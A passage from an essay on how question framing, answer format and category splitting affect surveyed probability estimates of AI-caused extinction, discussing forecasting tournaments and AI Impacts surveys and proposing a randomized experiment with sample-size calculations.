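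A fair test would subtract each forecaster's estimate of the total risk from the sum of their estimates for its parts, then average the differences. Comparing means would also work, but a few very high answers can dominate them.

Even if the judged parts clearly added up to more than the judged whole, that would not show which estimate to trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved specialists and superforecasters toward each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on those questions did not correlate with beliefs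 about existential risk.

### Percentages and odds

The way people state a probability can affect their estimate far more than the wording of the event. The tournament's organisers also surveyed members of the public, whose median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. They then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

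Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers to some extent, but Grace doubts that it undermines their 5%. Someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if those were failed attempts to write a tiny number. Those who had thought most about the social effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher answers, though they would have had the most time to compare the risk with other rare events. Grace adds that the effect had appeared only once, and that the lower answers are not necessarily better.

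The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks. The public sample's median was also 5% before it fell to 1 in 15 million, so some people who write 5% evidently do not stick to it. The point about researchers who have thought hard about AI is stronger, because members of the public had probably never considered the question. But people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to spend time thinking about one.

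The follow-up both asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, and the lowest probability among the quoted examples is close to the median answer. Readers of the institute's announcement proposed testing the two changes separately. One group would see rare events but answer in percentages, and another would answer in odds but see only common events, such as rolling a five with a die. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected than the public. Another reader pointed out that an effect a thousand times weaker would still change the experts' and superforecasters' estimates several hundredfold.

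The answer format matters for lists of routes even where it hardly affects an overall estimate. Grace would not be surprised if many answers of 0% or 1% really stood for tiny fractions of a percent, and rightly says that this would not change the median and would barely change the mean. But if a respondent enters 1% for each of 20 routes and means a tiny fraction of a percent each time, the routes add up to 20% when the intended total is far lower.

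Comparisons between surveys can mislead for the same reason. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports a median of around 15% among Americans for extinction from AI by 2100, three times what the tournament's public sample gave for extinction from any cause. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so the gap may not mean that people judged a part more likely than its whole. The most common answer in the American survey was about 1%.

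### A vote on three scenarios

The same problem of categories arose in a 2025 dispute over another Forecasting Research Institute project, a panel of experts who regularly make forecasts about AI. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. On average, they expected 28% to choose the slow scenario and 23% the rapid one.

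A critic objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, which left no separate category for people who expected less. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some homes have robots that make coffee and load the dishwasher. A co-author of the institute's report replied that the wording "best matching" puts all slower futures under "slow", and that any short list leaves gaps.

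The reply is logically right, because the three categories then cover everything, but it may not be enough psychologically. Dividing "slow" into two categories would raise its combined share under an equal split from one third to one half. If λ were 0.3, the panel's total for slow progress would rise by five percentage points, even though no one had learned anything new.

The critic also pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Two panelists who are 51% and 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" both answer 30%. In December 2025 the institute changed the report to describe the figures as predicted votes. The co-author said the panel was running tests of framing and response format, and promised to publish more about them.

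### The missing experiment

The 2023 answers may allow a partial test. AI Impacts asked 1,345 randomly chosen respondents to rate their concern about eleven AI scenarios, such as misinformation, dangerous groups making engineered viruses, and rulers using AI to control their populations. The question about extinction or disempowerment came at the end. If a list of dangers makes people think of more ways such an outcome could happen, these respondents should have given higher probabilities than the rest. With about 1,300 people in each group, a difference of 2.5 percentage points would probably be detectable. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could make this comparison.

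That would test only whether an earlier list reminds people of routes. In the experiment by Hadjichristidis and colleagues, an example had an effect only when it was part of the question. A proper test has to put the list in the question and randomly assign respondents to the groups below.

| What each group judges | Support theory | Noise model | People consider mainly the listed items |
|---|---|---|---|
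| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| The same, "through loss of control, misuse or in any other way" | Same or higher | Same | Same |
| The same, with far-fetched routes and "any other way" | Same or higher | Same | Lower |
| The packed event, against a list of ways humanity could avoid it | Same or lower | Same | Depends on the list |
| Loss of control, misuse and other routes, one group for each | Sum the same or higher | Sum higher | No clear prediction |

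The separate routes must not overlap, so the instructions would have to assign each extinction to one cause. For example, if criminals released an AI that then escaped their control, the extinction might count as misuse because the misuse came first. Afterwards, people who judged the packed description would say which routes they had considered. If most of them had thought only of loss of control, a higher answer from the second group would be as much a correction for the missed routes as a bias.

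The answers vary so much that the groups would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points between two groups, each needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation. With σ at 24 points, as in the AI Impacts surveys, detecting a 3-point effect takes about 1,000 people in each group. All 2,778 respondents of 2023 would not quite fill three.

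The test of separate routes needs far fewer respondents because the expected effect is larger. Under the noise model, three routes add 2d to the total, so even a d of 5% produces an excess of 10 points. Researchers could probably detect this by comparing the means of four groups of 200, one for the packed event and one for each route.

Half of each group should answer in percentages and half in odds, with no examples given for either. If the excess for separate routes largely disappeared in odds, it would come from people's reluctance to write very small percentages rather than from what a list brings to mind. The same groups could judge packed and listed versions of a smaller event, such as an AI system causing a certain amount of financial damage within a year. The outcome would be known by the end of that year, so researchers could check which version came closer to the truth.
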